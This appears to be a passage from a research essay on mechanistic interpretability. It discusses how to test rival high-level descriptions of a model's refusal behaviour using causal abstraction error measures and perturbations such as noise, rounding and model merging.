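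New inputs are most useful for choosing between descriptions when the descriptions predict different behavior. A question about the history of poisons, for example, is about a forbidden subject but would hurt nobody. If the model answers it, "would hurt someone" is the better description. More inputs like the ones already tested are less useful. For example, the parasitic directions also worked on held-out test sentences, because these had the same structure as the training sentences.

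Some researchers would accept several correct descriptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a network's learned structures contain an idealized explanation of its behaviour, so an explanation can be more or less faithful. But which explanation is best also depends on a person's existing concepts, goals and need for precision. Someone who wants to steer a model roughly can use a cruder description than someone who has to guarantee its safety. Méloux and colleagues give an example from physics, where Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions.

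This is reasonable for compatible descriptions. "The model is cautious" and "the model refuses when its activations pass a threshold along a certain direction" can both be true, and a customer and an engineer would want different ones. It does not help with "would hurt someone" and "is about a forbidden subject", because these make conflicting predictions about the poison question, so at most one can be right.

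The description that fits a network best is not always the most useful. In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues consider a network that follows a simple rule except on one input. A more complicated rule that includes the exception fits the network perfectly, but we can say the network made a mistake only if we describe it with the simple rule. Similarly, if a cautious model answers one oddly worded dangerous request, we could say that it misjudged the request or that it is cautious about everything except requests worded that way. People who say that a model fell short of its values are using the simpler description, even though it fits slightly less well.

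### Testing the tests

A test of descriptions is hard to check when nobody knows the right description. In their July 2026 comparison of more than 30 measures, Méloux and colleagues therefore used ten simulated systems with agreed high-level descriptions, including a gas, a population of predators and prey, and an early microprocessor. They created invalid cases by altering the system, the description or the map between them. A good measure should give valid descriptions a low error and invalid ones a high error.

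Their own measure, the Causal Abstraction Error, averages over many interventions the gap between what the high-level model predicts and what the system does. It also adds noise to the parts of the system that the high-level model leaves out, which should change nothing if those parts are irrelevant.

In the toy network, this step reveals the flaw in the map that computes Harmful from unit *a* alone. When noise raises *b* to 1 on a harmless request, the network refuses, but Harmful is still "no" because the map leaves out *b*.

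The team built six controlled tests with subtle faults. Only the new measure, the Causal Abstraction Error, detected all six, and it missed two without the noise step. Interchange intervention accuracy detected two.

About 30 interventions were enough to identify a bad description of most systems, but rare errors took more. At the rate the team calculated, a description wrong about one case in 1,000 would take roughly 2,500 interventions to expose. This matters for values because the most important differences between models may appear only in unusual situations.

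The measure does not solve the problem of contrived maps. It evaluates a description and map that someone supplies, and a sufficiently complicated map could still pass. It also does not determine which of several valid descriptions is the best explanation.

### Could perturbation choose between descriptions?

The noise step suggests a way to choose between descriptions that fit a network equally well. Researchers could keep each description and its map fixed, perturb the network with noise, rounding or merging, and prefer the description whose predictions still hold.

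A higher-level description survives a perturbation if its predictions remain correct, even if the network's behaviour changes. Suppose that, according to one description, a model refuses requests that score above 1 along a certain direction and answers the rest. If rounding lowers a request's score from 1.2 to 0.9 and the model then answers it, the prediction is correct. If the model still refuses that request, or starts answering requests that still score 1.2, the description fails.

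This method should eliminate some bad descriptions. A map that works like a lookup table depends on exact activations, so even slight noise should make it fail. A parasitic direction depends on a coincidental link between two unrelated directions, and a perturbation that changes only one of them could break the link. But mild noise might leave both directions intact, so the method would probably miss some parasitic directions.

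It is unclear whether anyone has compared rival descriptions of a model's values in this way. The experiments on noise, compression and merging described earlier did not, but some of them partly test a single description. Some of Kadadekar's compressed models refused far less even though their refusal direction hardly changed, so that direction alone is not an adequate description of refusal. The honesty direction in Llama-3.3-70B did better, since it still worked after fine-tuning.

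The method could favor vague descriptions because they survive perturbation more easily than precise ones. "The model writes fluent text" would outlast "the model declines requests that would hurt someone" under almost any perturbation, but it doesn't describe the model's values. Researchers should therefore compare only descriptions that make equally specific predictions about the same requests.

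They also must not refit the map after each perturbation. Chhabra and Khalili searched for a new refusal direction in every compressed copy, which made sense for their purpose but could hide a failure of the original description. Swapping hidden units is an exception, because the map has to follow the units to their new positions. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that an abstraction can carry over to a rewritten network in this way.

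The choice of perturbation can affect the result too. One description might be more robust to noise and another to rounding, and neither perturbation is a better test of which description is correct.

The most serious difficulty with testing descriptions by perturbation is that a perturbation can change the mechanism itself. If noise disables a circuit and a backup takes over, a correct description of the original circuit fails, while a description that mentions only behaviour survives. The method therefore favours higher-level descriptions, and the survival of one would be poor evidence that values belong to a higher level. The test is fairer between descriptions at the same level, such as "would hurt someone" and "is about a forbidden subject". But asking the model about the history of poisons is a simpler way to distinguish those two, so perturbation is most useful when rival descriptions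 agree about every request that researchers can think of.
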